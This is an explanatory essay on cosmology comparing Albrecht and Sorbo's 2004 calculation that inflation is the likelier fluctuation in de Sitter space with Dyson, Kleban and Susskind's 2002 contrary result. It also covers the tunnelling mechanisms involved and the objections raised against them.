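# Albrecht and Sorbo's "Can the universe afford inflation?" and the probability that our universe began as a fluctuation

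## The universe as a rare fluctuation, and the 2002 result against inflation

In *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), the cosmologists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo compared two ways that a universe that spends almost all of its time in equilibrium could produce a Big Bang like ours. A fluctuation could create a small patch that then undergoes inflation, a brief early period of very fast expansion, or it could create the hot early universe directly. They calculated that the route through inflation is exponentially more likely, the opposite of what Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had reported in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002).

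Both calculations treat the observed universe as a temporary fluctuation in a system that is otherwise in equilibrium. The idea comes from Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who in the late nineteenth century explained heat by the motion of atoms.

### Entropy and the arrow of time

The microstate of a box of gas is the exact position and momentum of every particle in it. An observer sees only coarse features such as temperature and pressure, and a great many microstates share the same coarse features. Entropy is the logarithm of their number, so a condition with entropy S contains e^S microstates (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1). Gas spread evenly through the box has vastly more microstates than gas in one corner. Gas released from the corner spreads out because nearly all the microstates available to it are spread-out ones. Equilibrium is the condition with the most microstates.

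The gas can still return to its earlier state, because entropy can drop by chance. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) gives the standard rule that the probability of a drop of size ΔS shrinks as e^(−ΔS). For a roomful of air, that probability is negligible on any human timescale, but such a drop is certain over unlimited time.

The counting argument also applies to the past, because the laws that govern the particles work equally well in both directions of time. It implies that a half-ordered state will probably become more disordered, and also that it probably came from a more disordered one. By this reasoning, a half-melted ice cube probably formed out of lukewarm water a few minutes ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* treats this as a false prediction that statistical mechanics has to avoid. The best-known remedy is the Past Hypothesis,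 the assumption that the universe began with extremely low entropy. On this assumption, entropy has been rising ever since, and half-melted ice cubes were more solid in the past, as we believe they were.

The early universe had low entropy even though it was a hot, nearly uniform gas. Such a gas would be close to equilibrium if gravity were negligible, but gravity pulls matter into clumps, and the end point of clumping is a black hole. Albrecht (2003), citing Roger Penrose, says in *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time* that the early universe had about 35 orders of magnitude less entropy than a black hole with the mass of the observed universe.

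### Boltzmann's answer, and inflation's

Boltzmann, crediting his "old assistant, Dr. Schuetz", suggested that such an unlikely start could have happened by chance. In his proposal, the universe is eternal and in equilibrium as a whole, but rare fluctuations lower the entropy in some places. Living things could exist only near such a fluctuation, so they would find themselves there.

The problem with Boltzmann's hypothesis is that small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a universe that began as a fluctuation should contain no more order than its observers require. Richard Feynman likewise told first-year students that if our order came from a fluctuation, any part of the world we looked at for the first time should be a jumble, which it never is. The extreme case is the Boltzmann brain, an observer with false memories who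 forms in a brief random fluctuation. Such an observer requires far less order than a galaxy does, so under Boltzmann's hypothesis, such brains should be far more common than people with a real past.

Cosmologists proposed inflation in the early 1980s to solve what looked like a separate problem, which was that the standard Big Bang needs very precise initial conditions. Space has to begin almost exactly flat, because the expansion drives it away from flatness, and matter has to begin almost uniform, because gravity pulls it into clumps. There was also too little time for any physical process to even out the regions we now see. Inflation provides such a process. A field called the inflaton briefly holds a large energy density, which makes space expand exponentially, and the expansion flattens and smooths whatever was there. The energy then turns into hot matter and the ordinary Big Bang begins,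 in a region that typically extends far beyond what we can observe.

This account still needs an unlikely start. Albrecht said explicitly that an arrow of time requires one, and that inflation only shifts the requirement to the inflaton, which must itself begin in a very special state. He argued for inflation on the grounds that this state need occur only in a small region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less favorable to the strategy, since arbitrary initial conditions do not produce inflation either. Nobody can calculate whether a fluctuation into inflation is more probable than one directly into the Big Bang without first specifying what is fluctuating.

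### De Sitter space as a closed box

In 1998, astronomers discovered that cosmic expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, Λ, which is a fixed energy density of empty space. Expansion dilutes matter but not Λ, so if Λ is truly constant, it eventually makes up almost all of the universe's energy density. The universe then approaches de Sitter space, a nearly empty state whose expansion accelerates for ever.

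A horizon surrounds every observer in de Sitter space. Beyond a certain distance the space in between expands so fast that no signal ever arrives. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that this horizon, like that of a black hole, has a temperature and an entropy. In Planck units, where the speed of light, Newton's constant, Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant all equal 1, the formulas are short:

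R = √(3/Λ)  T = 1/(2πR)  S_Λ = πR²

Here R is the radius of the horizon, and the entropy S_Λ is a quarter of the horizon's area. For the measured value of Λ, the radius is of order ten billion light-years and the temperature is about 10^−33 electronvolts, or roughly 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero. Carroll puts the entropy at about 10^122. Dyson and colleagues used 10^120, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

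In the far future, space stays at a fixed, very low temperature forever, which is close to what Boltzmann had imagined. Dyson and colleagues took this similarity literally. They treated the causal patch, the region that one observer can both influence and receive signals from, as the complete universe, a closed box with the horizon as its wall. They did so because string theorists studying black holes had learned to trust a quantum description that covers one side of the horizon and to distrust one that covers both. In this view, called horizon complementarity, other observers' patches are other descriptions of the same underlying system rather than additional parts of it.

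The entropy of such a box is at most S_Λ, so it has about e^(S_Λ), or e^(10^120), states. Under ordinary quantum mechanics, an isolated system with finitely many states repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to any state it has occupied. This is the quantum version of a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, and it means that the de Sitter box, even after it reaches equilibrium, will eventually produce a new low-entropy beginning. The typical wait for a fluctuation down to entropy S′ is e^(S_Λ − S′). For a fluctuation into inflation, this is about e^(10^120), a number so large that it makes no practical difference whether the unit is years or Planck times. Dyson and colleagues remarked that dismissing such spans as unphysical "may be a symptom of extreme temporal provincialism".

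The argument depends heavily on this finiteness. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015), argued that a patch which can settle completely into the de Sitter vacuum reaches a stationary state, in which nothing further happens. But they agreed that recurrences and fluctuations should follow if horizon complementarity holds and Λ is the true minimum of the vacuum energy, the case Dyson and colleagues considered.

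In a simplified model with two dimensions of space, Dyson and colleagues found that the total energy of the patch is the same whatever it contains. A fluctuation that forms a new universe takes degrees of freedom from the horizon and turns them into matter, radiation or vacuum energy inside the patch. This lowers the entropy but requires no net energy.

### The odds against inflation

To get from recurrences to probabilities, Dyson and colleagues needed the ergodic assumption: over long times a system spends equal time in each of its microstates. The chance of catching the box in some condition is then that condition's share of all the microstates. A fluctuation F starts in equilibrium, sinks to a lowest entropy S_F and climbs back, and Albrecht and Sorbo wrote its probability as

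P_F = e^(S_F) / e^(S_Λ) = e^(S_F − S_Λ)

The probability of a fluctuation has to be calculated from its entropy at the lowest point. Albrecht (2003), in the conference slides *Inflation and Causal Patch Physics*, warned that using the entropy at any earlier or later moment gives the wrong answer. Many shallower fluctuations also reach the conditions that a deep one passes through as its entropy rises again.

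Albrecht and Sorbo then put numbers to the two routes. During inflation the universe looks like a de Sitter space with a very small horizon. They took the energy scale of inflation to be 10^−2.5 of the Planck mass, and the entropy goes as the inverse fourth power of that ratio, which gives 10^10. On the direct route the lowest point is the hot early universe, with an entropy of about 10^85. (The figure today is nearer 10^90, because of black holes, but today is not the bottom of the fluctuation.) Dividing one probability by the other removes S_Λ:

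P(inflation) / P(direct Big Bang) = e^(10^10 − 10^85) ≈ e^(−10^85)

The 10^10 is negligible beside 10^85. In his slides, Albrecht called the outcome "a stunning failure of inflation".

Most cosmologists would have guessed the opposite, and Albrecht and Sorbo used a box of radiation at room temperature to explain why. All the radiation in one cubic centimetre at the corner of the box could, by chance, crowd into a single cubic millimetre. The radiation from two cubic centimetres is less likely to crowd into the same cubic millimetre, by a factor of e^(5×10^8). The crowded region would have more entropy in the second case, but the formula uses the entropy of the whole box, and more of the box would be out of equilibrium. By this reasoning, a small inflating patch should be relatively likely, because nearly everything else stays in equilibrium and keeps nearly all of S_Λ.

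In the causal-patch picture, an observer inside an inflating region must count what lies within its horizon, which has a radius of around 10^5 Planck lengths, as the entire universe. The figure of 10^10 is therefore the entropy of the whole system. For inflation to begin, a universe with e^(10^120) available states must fluctuate into one of only e^(10^10), so the smallness that seemed to make inflation more likely makes it less likely. A direct Big Bang is far more probable because its lowest entropy is 10^85.

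Inflation also cannot make up the loss by volume. Its defenders usually give it credit for creating enormous regions, each with room for many universes like the one we see, but Albrecht noted that a single causal patch is not much larger than the observed universe, so it contains no extra volume to count.

### A universe at ten degrees

Albrecht and Sorbo describe the problem as a contest between two routes, whereas Dyson and colleagues had started from the present. They took the entropy of observable matter today to be of order 10^100, which means that e^(10^100) microstates would look exactly like our world. Quantum evolution never merges two distinct states into one, so an inflationary beginning with e^(10^10) microstates can lead to only e^(10^10) of them. All the others have different pasts. If we trace one of them back far enough, it dissolves into the thermal bath. Its actual history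 is therefore an extremely unlikely series of coincidences in which the bath assembles a universe with its galaxies already in place. Moving a few particles at the outset would prevent this, but such histories still dominate because there are so many of them.

This is the same problem as the half-melted ice cube, applied to the whole universe. The Past Hypothesis avoids it by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. A theory in which every beginning is a chance fluctuation can't simply assume this, because the theory itself determines how probable each beginning is.

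The problem gets worse when the present is allowed to vary. Dyson and colleagues imagined a universe like ours, except that a little of its matter is replaced by extra microwave background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, which raises the radiation's temperature from 2.7 to 10 degrees above absolute zero. Stars, galaxies and the abundances of the elements stay the same. The entropy of radiation grows as the cube of its temperature, so the hotter background has about fifty times as much entropy as ours. Under the ergodic rule, probability grows exponentially with entropy, so this hotter universe is far more likely than ours.

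By the usual physics, a world with a 10-kelvin sky and the normal elements could not exist, because the extra heat would have destroyed fragile atomic nuclei in the early universe and left the wrong mix of elements. But some history does lead to such a world, because one can always run its state backwards until it looks thermal. In that history, nuclei assemble and survive through extremely unlikely coincidences. Histories of this kind again outnumber the ordinary ones, so a world at 10 kelvin with the normal elements is vastly more likely than one at 2.7. Life could exist in either. Cosmologists in a recurring universe should therefore expect to measure a warmer sky and be unable to explain the amount of helium. In our universe, they measure 2.7 kelvin and can explain the helium rather well.

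I would be hard to rescue the scheme by adjusting its numbers, since the gaps between the exponents are so wide.

Dyson and colleagues instead looked for a way to avoid the problem by changing their assumptions. An unknown agent might have started the universe in a low-entropy state, but that helps only with the first cycle, and peculiar worlds would still dominate the endless recurrences afterwards. The system might not be ergodic, so that histories that pass through inflation never enter the peculiar regions. They thought this very unlikely, and it would not explain why we are on such a history. Some unknown feature might give extra weight to inflationary beginnings, though they had "no idea what this feature would be".

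That left three premises to question: that Λ is fundamental, that holography and complementarity apply to de Sitter space, and that quantum evolution preserves the number of states. Dyson and colleagues leaned towards dropping the first, and suggested that we may not live in a world with a true cosmological constant. The acceleration that astronomers observe would then be real but temporary. Albrecht left more open whether to give up inflation, a non-zero cosmological constant or the causal-patch rule, at least in the rough form Dyson and colleagues had used. In 2004 he and Sorbo kept inflation and the cosmological constant, and calculated without the causal-patch rule.

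## How Albrecht and Sorbo made inflation the likelier fluctuation

In 2002, Dyson and colleagues found inflation to be the less likely fluctuation because they counted only the entropy inside the inflating patch. Albrecht and Sorbo also counted the entropy of the space around the patch.

Albrecht and Sorbo consider a box of radiation in which some of the radiation crowds into a corner. The entropy of the box is then its equilibrium entropy minus the entropy of the radiation in the corner, so fluctuations that disturb less of the box are likelier.

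The same subtraction in de Sitter space also requires knowing how much entropy the surroundings lose when something forms in them.

### What a lump of matter costs

Nearly all the entropy of de Sitter space belongs to its horizon, and a mass inside the horizon makes it shrink. Gibbons and Hawking worked this out in the 1970s. Around a spherical mass M in de Sitter space, there is a horizon wherever the function

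f(r) = 1 − 2M/r − r²/R²

equals zero. Here r is the distance from the centre, R is the horizon radius of empty de Sitter space, and the units are Planck units. With no mass, the only solution is r = R. A small mass pulls against the expansion and moves the horizon inward to about R − M. The horizon's entropy is π times its radius squared, so it falls from πR² to about πR² − 2πRM.

Albrecht and Sorbo wrote this loss in terms of entropies. A black hole of mass M has a radius of 2M and therefore an entropy S_M = 4πM². Multiplying by S_Λ = πR² and taking the square root gives √(S_Λ S_M) = 2πRM, which is exactly the amount the horizon loses. The total entropy with the mass present is then

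S = S_Λ − √(S_Λ S_M)

A strict calculation would add back the entropy of the object itself. A black hole's entropy, S_M, is much smaller than the loss as long as the hole is much smaller than the horizon. Ordinary matter of the same mass has even less entropy.

The square root makes the rule look more exotic than it is. The temperature of de Sitter space is T = 1/(2πR), so 2πRM is simply M/T, and the probability of the fluctuation is

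P = e^(−M/T)

This is the Boltzmann factor, which gives the odds of finding an object of energy M in a bath at temperature T. Albrecht (2014), in *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, pointed out the equivalence and found it rather remarkable, since the derivation used only the geometry of a horizon. Because de Sitter space is so cold, even small objects require an enormous reduction in entropy, about 10^65 units for one gram of matter.

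This part of the argument is well supported. Dyson and colleagues had found the same proportionality in their model with two dimensions of space, where an object takes from the horizon a number of degrees of freedom equal to its mass times the horizon radius, but they did not use it in their estimates of probability. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021) gives e^(−M/T) as the expected rate for any object much smaller than the horizon, but notes that the direct calculation for black holes was "somewhat controversial". A black hole in de Sitter space is usually hotter than the horizon around it, so the two are out of equilibrium, and the geometry used to compute the rate has sharp points where it should be smooth.

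Morvan, van der Schaar and Visser (2022), in *On the Euclidean Action of de Sitter Black Holes and Constrained Instantons*, dealt with the sharp points by holding the black hole's mass fixed during the calculation. They recovered the expected result that the probability depends on the drop in total entropy, which is 2πRM for small masses. They also found that the entropy keeps falling almost linearly as the mass grows, up to the largest black hole that fits inside the horizon, for which the drop is a third of S_Λ. *Nucleation of charged quantum de-Sitter₃ black holes* (2024) applies the same principle to charged black holes in a space with one fewer dimension.

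### The direct Big Bang and the warmer universe

Albrecht and Sorbo first applied the rule to the direct Big Bang. Its lowest entropy, 10^85, is far below the 10^120 of de Sitter space, so they treated it as a small local disturbance that leaves most of the horizon unchanged. The fluctuation then lowers the total entropy by √(10^120 × 10^85) = 10^102.5, which gives it a probability of about e^(−10^102.5). The 2002 estimate was close to e^(−10^120).

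On its own, this change makes inflation even less likely relative to its rival. If the inflating patch still counts as the whole universe, with an entropy of 10^10, its probability stays near e^(−10^120) while its rival's rises. The odds against inflation go from e^(10^85) to about e^(10^120).

But the rule also reverses the 2002 result that a universe at ten degrees is more probable than ours. The extra radiation still adds its own entropy, but it reduces the horizon's entropy by far more. With fifty times the entropy in radiation, the overall reduction in entropy grows by a factor of about seven, from 10^102.5 to roughly 2 × 10^103, which makes the warmer universe less likely than ours by a factor of about e^(2 × 10^103).

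The preference has changed direction, and the rule now favours universes that are smaller or emptier than ours or, at the extreme, a lone brain.

Applying the same rule to the inflating patch, whose entropy is 10^10, gives an entropy drop of √(10^120 × 10^10) = 10^65, which would make inflation far likelier than the direct Big Bang. Albrecht and Sorbo wrote this down as an expression of what most cosmologists already believed, but they did not base their argument on it. An inflating region has its own horizon, and general relativity does not let such a region grow out of a small lump by ordinary means, so they needed to identify a process that could produce one.

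### Tunnelling into inflation

Albrecht and Sorbo used a process named after Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven, who calculated it in 1990. It begins with a seed, a small ball of space in which the inflaton has a high energy density, surrounded by a thin wall. The energy inside has negative pressure, so the ordinary space outside pushes the wall inward, and the wall's tension also pulls it inward. A small ball therefore expands to a maximum size, then collapses into a black hole instead of inflating. According to *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, it can escape collapse in classical physics only by violating either a standard condition on the energy of matter or the conjecture that singularities are always hidden behind horizons.

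Einstein's equations also allow a much larger ball of the same mass, which expands for ever. Aguirre and Johnson, in *Two Tunnels to Inflation*, compare the wall to a particle near a hill. The collapsing ball corresponds to a particle that rolls part of the way up and falls back, and the growing ball to a particle on the far side. Classically, the collapsing ball can't become the growing one, because the particle never has enough energy to get over the top. A quantum particle can tunnel through the hill, and on this account so can the wall.

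After tunnelling, the inflating region lies beyond a wormhole, a narrow throat that connects it to the space where the seed formed. It grows into new space without pushing anything aside. Someone in the original space would see only a small black hole. Albrecht adds that this hole soon evaporates, although the cosmological horizon stays slightly shrunken until the hole's radiation reaches it.

Albrecht (2009), in *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology*, compares de Sitter space to a heat bath. The seed draws only a little energy from it, so the surroundings keep their entropy. After the tunnelling, the quantum state describes both the old space, which now contains a small black hole, and the new space, which is inflating. Albrecht and Sorbo count the entropy of both. Physicists disagree about whether quantum gravity permits such a state.

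The probability of the whole process is the probability that the seed forms times the probability that it tunnels. The seed is a lump of mass M, so the horizon-shrinkage rule gives e^(−M/T). For the tunnelling, Albrecht and Sorbo took a formula that Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski had derived in 1990 by a different method from that of Farhi and colleagues, with equivalent results. For all but the heaviest seeds, it reduces to

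P_tunnel ≈ e^(−(S_I − S_M)) ≈ e^(−S_I)

where S_I ≈ 10^10 is the entropy of the inflating patch and S_M is that of a black hole with the seed's mass. The full formula has another term for the wall, but for light seeds and a realistic wall tension it amounts to a few thousandths. Putting the two steps together gives

P_I ≈ e^(−M/T) × e^(−S_I)

In the 2002 calculation, 10^10 was all the entropy left in the universe, so a smaller value made inflation less likely. Here it determines how much tunnelling reduces the probability of inflation, so a smaller value makes inflation more likely. Its value hardly matters, though, because forming the seed reduces the probability far more.

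According to the formula, the lightest possible seed is the most probable. If M is zero, an inflating universe appears out of nothing, and its probability depends only on the tunnelling. But the calculation treats the wall as infinitely thin and gravity as nearly classical, and both assumptions should fail for very small seeds. Albrecht and Sorbo therefore set a lower limit on S_M and tried two values. If the thin-wall approximation fails first, the limit might be about 10^5, which corresponds to a seed of roughly two milligrams and a probability of e^(−10^62.5). If the formula works down to the Planck scale, the limit is about 1, the seed weighs a few micrograms, and the probability is e^(−10^60).

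The seed also has a maximum mass, equal to about half the radius of the inflating patch's horizon in Planck units. Above that mass, there are no collapsing solutions to tunnel from. With S_I at 10^10, the maximum is a little over half a gram. A seed that heavy would still have a probability of about e^(−10^65), so inflation remains far more likely than the direct Big Bang, at e^(−10^102.5), for any allowed seed mass. Albrecht later preferred a seed of 1.3 grams, the mass of inflaton energy that fills a region about the size of its own horizon. He assumed a somewhat lower energy scale for inflation, which makes the horizon larger and allows heavier seeds. The probability is again about e^(−10^65).

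The table compares the 2002 and 2004 results. For the warmer universe, it assumes that the early radiation had fifty times its usual entropy.

| | 2002 rule | 2004 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation into inflation | e^(10^10 − 10^120) | e^(−10^62.5) to e^(−10^60) |
| Direct Big Bang | e^(10^85 − 10^120) | e^(−10^102.5) |
| Universe at ten degrees | e^(5×10^86 − 10^120) | e^(−2×10^103) |
| Inflation compared with direct Big Bang | e^(−10^85) | e^(10^102.5) |
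| Ten degrees compared with direct Big Bang at 2.7 | e^(5×10^86) | e^(−2×10^103) |

### Checking the formulas

The preprint of the 2004 paper contains a sign error. Its combined formula for inflation reverses the signs of the tunnelling terms given by the paper's own tunnelling formula, so it multiplies by e^(S_I) where it should divide. The error makes no practical difference at the seed masses in question, since 10^10 is negligible beside 10^60. It does matter in the limit of zero mass, which Albrecht and Sorbo said would also be fine for their purposes, because the formula then gives a "probability" of e^(10^10), far greater than one. The 2009 paper has the correct sign.

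Aguirre and Johnson found that the tunnelling equations don't determine the overall sign of the exponent, so one has to choose the sign that keeps the probability below one. Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski had assumed that the space outside the seed has no cosmological constant, and Albrecht and Sorbo expected that including one would make no real difference. Aguirre and Johnson included it, combined the tunnelling probability with the probability of forming the seed, calculated as before from how much the seed shrinks the horizon, and again found that the lightest seeds are the most likely.

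The estimate for the direct Big Bang is much weaker. The horizon-shrinkage rule requires a mass, which Albrecht and Sorbo calculated by treating radiation with an entropy of 10^85 as if it were a black hole with that entropy. Such a black hole would have a mass of only about 10^4 suns. Radiation has far less entropy than a black hole of equal mass, so this badly underestimates how much matter a Big Bang like ours needs. Albrecht and Sorbo said in a footnote that the assumption might not be exactly right, but that corrections were unlikely to change the qualitative result.

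Albrecht and Sorbo were right about the result, though the correction is large. By Albrecht's earlier estimate, a black hole with the mass of the observed universe would have about 35 orders of magnitude more entropy than the early universe had, or about 10^120. The rule then gives an entropy reduction of √(10^120 × 10^120) = 10^120, the whole entropy of de Sitter space. The rule is accurate only for small masses, so this figure should not be taken literally. But it does show that our Big Bang would involve most of de Sitter space, which makes it even less likely than the 2004 paper claimed.

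In 2009 Albrecht dropped the 2004 expression for the direct Big Bang, which he now found "less compelling", and went back to the 2002 one. His reasoning was that a direct Big Bang is the time reverse of our own universe's decay into empty de Sitter space. The relevant entropy is then simply that of the observed universe, either 10^85 or 10^100 depending on the moment one chooses, and the probability is about e^(−10^120) in both cases. Inflation, at e^(−10^65), wins by more than before. (The printed ratio has the Big Bang's entropy in a place where the seed's belongs, which is another harmless slip.)

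The revision restores the 2002 expression, so a direct fluctuation into a universe at ten degrees is once again more likely than one into a universe at 2.7 degrees. Both are so much rarer than inflation that this no longer matters, provided that inflation can start by tunnelling. The 2009 argument therefore depends on tunnelling, whereas in the 2004 version ordinary cosmic history was more likely than the warmer universe even without inflation. Susskind (2021), in *Three Impossible Theories*, multiplies the same two probabilities, for the seed and for the tunnelling, but does so to argue that the process conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics.

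### Why an infinite universe does not rescue the 2002 scheme

Defenders of inflation might hope that eternal inflation offers another way around the 2002 result. In many models, once inflation starts, it always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions that stop inflating and become universes like ours. If a single start leads to infinitely many Big Bangs, it seems that no finite improbability could count against it. A de Sitter box is finite, so it has no room for this process, but the assumption that we live in such a box may be wrong.

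Albrecht and Sorbo tested this idea by letting the box grow. They assumed that something other than Λ, such as a slowly changing field, drives the acceleration we see today, and kept Λ only to make the universe finite. As Λ goes to zero, the horizon radius goes to infinity, which leaves more and more room for eternal inflation. But the entropy S_Λ = 3π/Λ also goes to infinity. If starting inflation still means that the whole universe drops to an entropy of 10^10, the probability of that drop goes to zero.

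To compare inflation with a direct Big Bang, they used the version in which only the Big Bang benefits from the horizon-shrinkage rule. The odds of inflation are then about e^(−S_Λ), while the extra volume contributes only a power of 1/Λ. Halving Λ from its present value would multiply the volume inside the horizon by about 2.8 and the odds by a further e^(−10^120), so the extra volume can never make up for the lower odds.

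This argument works only if the rule applies to the direct Big Bang. In the original 2002 formula, S_Λ cancels and the odds stay at e^(−10^85) however small Λ becomes, so a volume factor that grows without limit would eventually outweigh them. Albrecht later returned to the 2002 formula for the direct Big Bang, which makes the argument weaker than it looked in 2004. Albrecht and Sorbo acknowledged at the time that there are probably other ways to take the limit. In 2014, Albrecht repeated the argument as a reason to suspect that infinite theories have hidden fine-tuning in their starting conditions, but he did not consider it conclusive.

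In the tunnelling calculation, the same limit favours inflation. Both the seed and the direct Big Bang become less likely as the box grows, but the seed's probability falls more slowly because the seed is much lighter. The seed therefore becomes increasingly likely relative to the direct Big Bang.

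## Whether an inflating patch can form this way

In the 2004 calculation, inflation is the more likely origin of our universe only if a small seed can tunnel into an inflating region and leave the space around it almost undisturbed. Physicists have questioned nearly every step of this process. Albrecht defended it in two later papers as part of a programme he named de Sitter equilibrium cosmology, in which our universe is one fluctuation of an eternal, finite de Sitter system. He likes the programme because an eternal equilibrium has no initial conditions to explain, and because a finite system avoids the infinities that make probabilities hard to define in eternal inflation. But he has to take the arrow of time as given, because such a system would almost certainly be empty at a randomly chosen moment.

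### Whether the old space keeps its entropy

In the 2004 calculation, the old space and the inflating region use different parts of one quantum system. Albrecht wrote in 2014 that the two parts should barely interact while the new universe inflates, heats up and goes through its ordinary history. Once it has thinned out into de Sitter space, the two parts should rejoin and the system should return to a single equilibrium.

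The causal-patch view allows no second part, so the old space can't hold on to its entropy while inflation goes on elsewhere.

If the seed weighs about a gram, the old horizon loses about 10^65 units of entropy, but the hot early universe that inflation produces has about 10^85. The two spaces together would then have more than 10^120, the maximum for the whole system. This is awkward for Albrecht's proposal, but a point he made in 2009 suggests an answer. Only a tiny fraction of the microstates that look like a hot early universe could have come out of inflation, so a Big Bang that starts with inflation has much less entropy than it appears to have, and takes less entropy from its surroundings. Nobody yet has the theory of quantum gravity needed to tell whether a finite system can hold both spaces in this way.

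In *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology*, the physicist Tom Banks doubted that a single quantum theory has to cover both. He argued that two solutions of Einstein's equations may belong to different quantum theories, with different rules for how states change over time. He called this part of his "religious credo" because nobody can prove it at present.

Banks used the principle mainly against Dyson and colleagues. He thought that the rule governing the recurrences of de Sitter space acts too slowly to describe ordinary cosmic history, and that a second, approximate rule governs the matter in a new universe for as long as any matter remains. On this account, nobody has shown that the recurrences include a universe at ten degrees. Banks did accept that fluctuations into inflation could happen, and thought that a small de Sitter space might be a subsystem of a larger one. But he wanted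 a convincing calculation for each kind of transition, and the calculation he took as his model described a different tunnelling process from the one Albrecht and Sorbo had used.

### A rival tunnelling process

In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated how space with a high vacuum energy decays into space with a lower one. A bubble of the low-energy space appears by tunnelling and then expands. Ki-Myeong Lee and Erick Weinberg argued in 1987 that the same mathematical solution also describes the reverse, a jump from low energy to high. If S_I is the entropy of the inflating patch, the two rates satisfy

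rate up / rate down = e^(S_I − S_Λ)

Physicists call this relation detailed balance. In equilibrium, each transition happens as often as its reverse. The system spends far more time in the condition with more states, so it must leave that condition at a far lower rate.

With entropies of 10^10 and 10^120, the ratio is e^(10^10 − 10^120), the probability that Dyson and colleagues gave for inflation in 2002. The downward rate is at least e^(−10^10), so including it makes no practical difference. The results agree because the bubble in the upward jump starts larger than the horizon of the old space. It replaces everything an observer there could see, so no surroundings are left to keep their entropy.

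Semiclassical tunnelling can therefore give either answer, depending on which process occurs, as Albrecht acknowledged in 2009. If both processes are possible, the Farhi–Guth–Guven process is much faster, and our universe is more likely to have begun with inflation than without it. If only the Coleman–De Luccia process is possible, the 2002 result holds. The dispute began over how to count entropy, but it is now largely about whether the Farhi–Guth–Guven process can occur.

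Aguirre and Johnson compared the two processes in a single framework. In both, a seed tunnels through the same barrier, but the large bubble ends up beyond a wormhole in one and beyond the cosmological horizon in the other. As the seed's mass goes to zero, the latter process becomes the one that Coleman and De Luccia studied.

Either process can be the faster one. For seeds of zero mass, the wormhole process is faster whenever the exponent for the Coleman–De Luccia process is more than half the entropy of the old space. For a jump from our nearly empty future into inflation, that exponent is almost the whole entropy, 10^120, while the exponent for the wormhole process is about 10^10. Albrecht and Sorbo therefore ranked the two correctly, provided that both occur. Aguirre and Johnson concluded that the question of which processes occur "remains open".

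### Objections to the wormhole process

Farhi, Guth and Guven used a path integral, which adds up contributions from all the geometries that could connect the starting state to the final one. The geometry that dominates their sum is not a proper space, because it covers part of the region outside the bubble twice. Many physicists doubt that such a geometry should count. Albrecht replied that Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski obtained the same rate by a method without this peculiarity. But Aguirre and Johnson, who used that method themselves, wrote that the same defective geometry lies behind both calculations and that the second method only postpones the difficulty. If so, the agreement between the two methods is weaker support for the rate than Albrecht suggested.

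Another objection is that the calculated rate stays finite even as the seed's mass goes to zero. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) calls this limit "a bit strange", since the original space seems to play no part in making the new one. Aguirre and Johnson asked what is fluctuating there, and what the rate means: "probability per unit what?" Albrecht expects a better calculation to remove the problem, because the thin-wall approximation should fail before the mass reaches zero.

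This deals with massless seeds, but Aguirre and Johnson saw a similar problem with heavier ones. The tunnelling creates a wormhole, and behind it lie the inflating bubble and a large region of the old kind of space. The process seems to create new degrees of freedom.

They did not think these oddities ruled the process out, because the alternative has oddities too. As the seed gets heavier, the barrier gets narrower, and at the maximum mass the bubbles before and after tunnelling should be the same. When the inflating region has a much higher vacuum energy than its surroundings, this is true of the wormhole process but not of the one through the cosmological horizon. The wormhole process makes better sense for heavy seeds and the other for light ones.

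Aguirre and Johnson had found that a seed which grows and then collapses is also unstable, with small ripples in its wall getting larger. To tunnel as calculated, the seed has to form as an almost perfect sphere close to its maximum size. They expected some seeds to do so, but thought the ripples might change the tunnelling rate significantly.

The most serious objection comes from string theory. In *Inflation in AdS/CFT*, Ben Freivogel and colleagues studied inflating bubbles using a correspondence between a theory of gravity in anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant, and an ordinary quantum theory, without gravity, on the boundary of that space. Physicists are confident that the boundary theory is unitary, which means that it preserves information and never turns a pure state (one specified as completely as quantum mechanics allows) into a mixed state (one with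 some information missing).

According to Aguirre and Johnson, Freivogel and colleagues found that a bubble inflating behind a wormhole corresponds to a mixed state, which no unitary process, including tunnelling, could produce from an ordinary pure state. The calculation does not explain why the semiclassical method fails. *Dynamics of false vacuum bubbles* (2009) similarly concludes that when a bubble separates from its surroundings, information is lost unless something duplicates it.

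Albrecht answered that the correspondence cannot describe processes in which the boundary of space itself fluctuates, so the result may reflect a limit of the method. His answer has some merit, because if the full quantum state covers two spaces, a theory of only one of them should describe a mixed state even though the whole is pure. But this requires degrees of freedom outside the boundary theory, and many string theorists regard that theory as complete. Albrecht also can't simply give up unitarity, because the recurrences in his finite system depend on it. The 2005 result concerns a negative cosmological constant, so it does not settle what happens in our universe, but it is a good reason to doubt the process.

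In *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, Ken Olum, Param Upadhyay and Alexander Vilenkin gave a more general argument that small inflating regions can form. No conservation law forbids the process, so they expect it to happen at some rate, whether or not anyone can find a well-behaved geometry for it. A field in de Sitter space fluctuates much as it would in a heat bath, and a large enough local fluctuation could carry the field over the energy barrier into the inflating state.

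They assumed a seed near the top of the range that Albrecht and Sorbo allowed, and called their formula for the rate a "plausible guess". The calculation behind it seems reliable when the vacuum energies of the two spaces are similar, but here the energies differ by a factor of about 10^110. They also noted that no classical heat bath could produce such a region, which casts some doubt on using a thermal formula at all.

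### Forming as the reverse of dissolving

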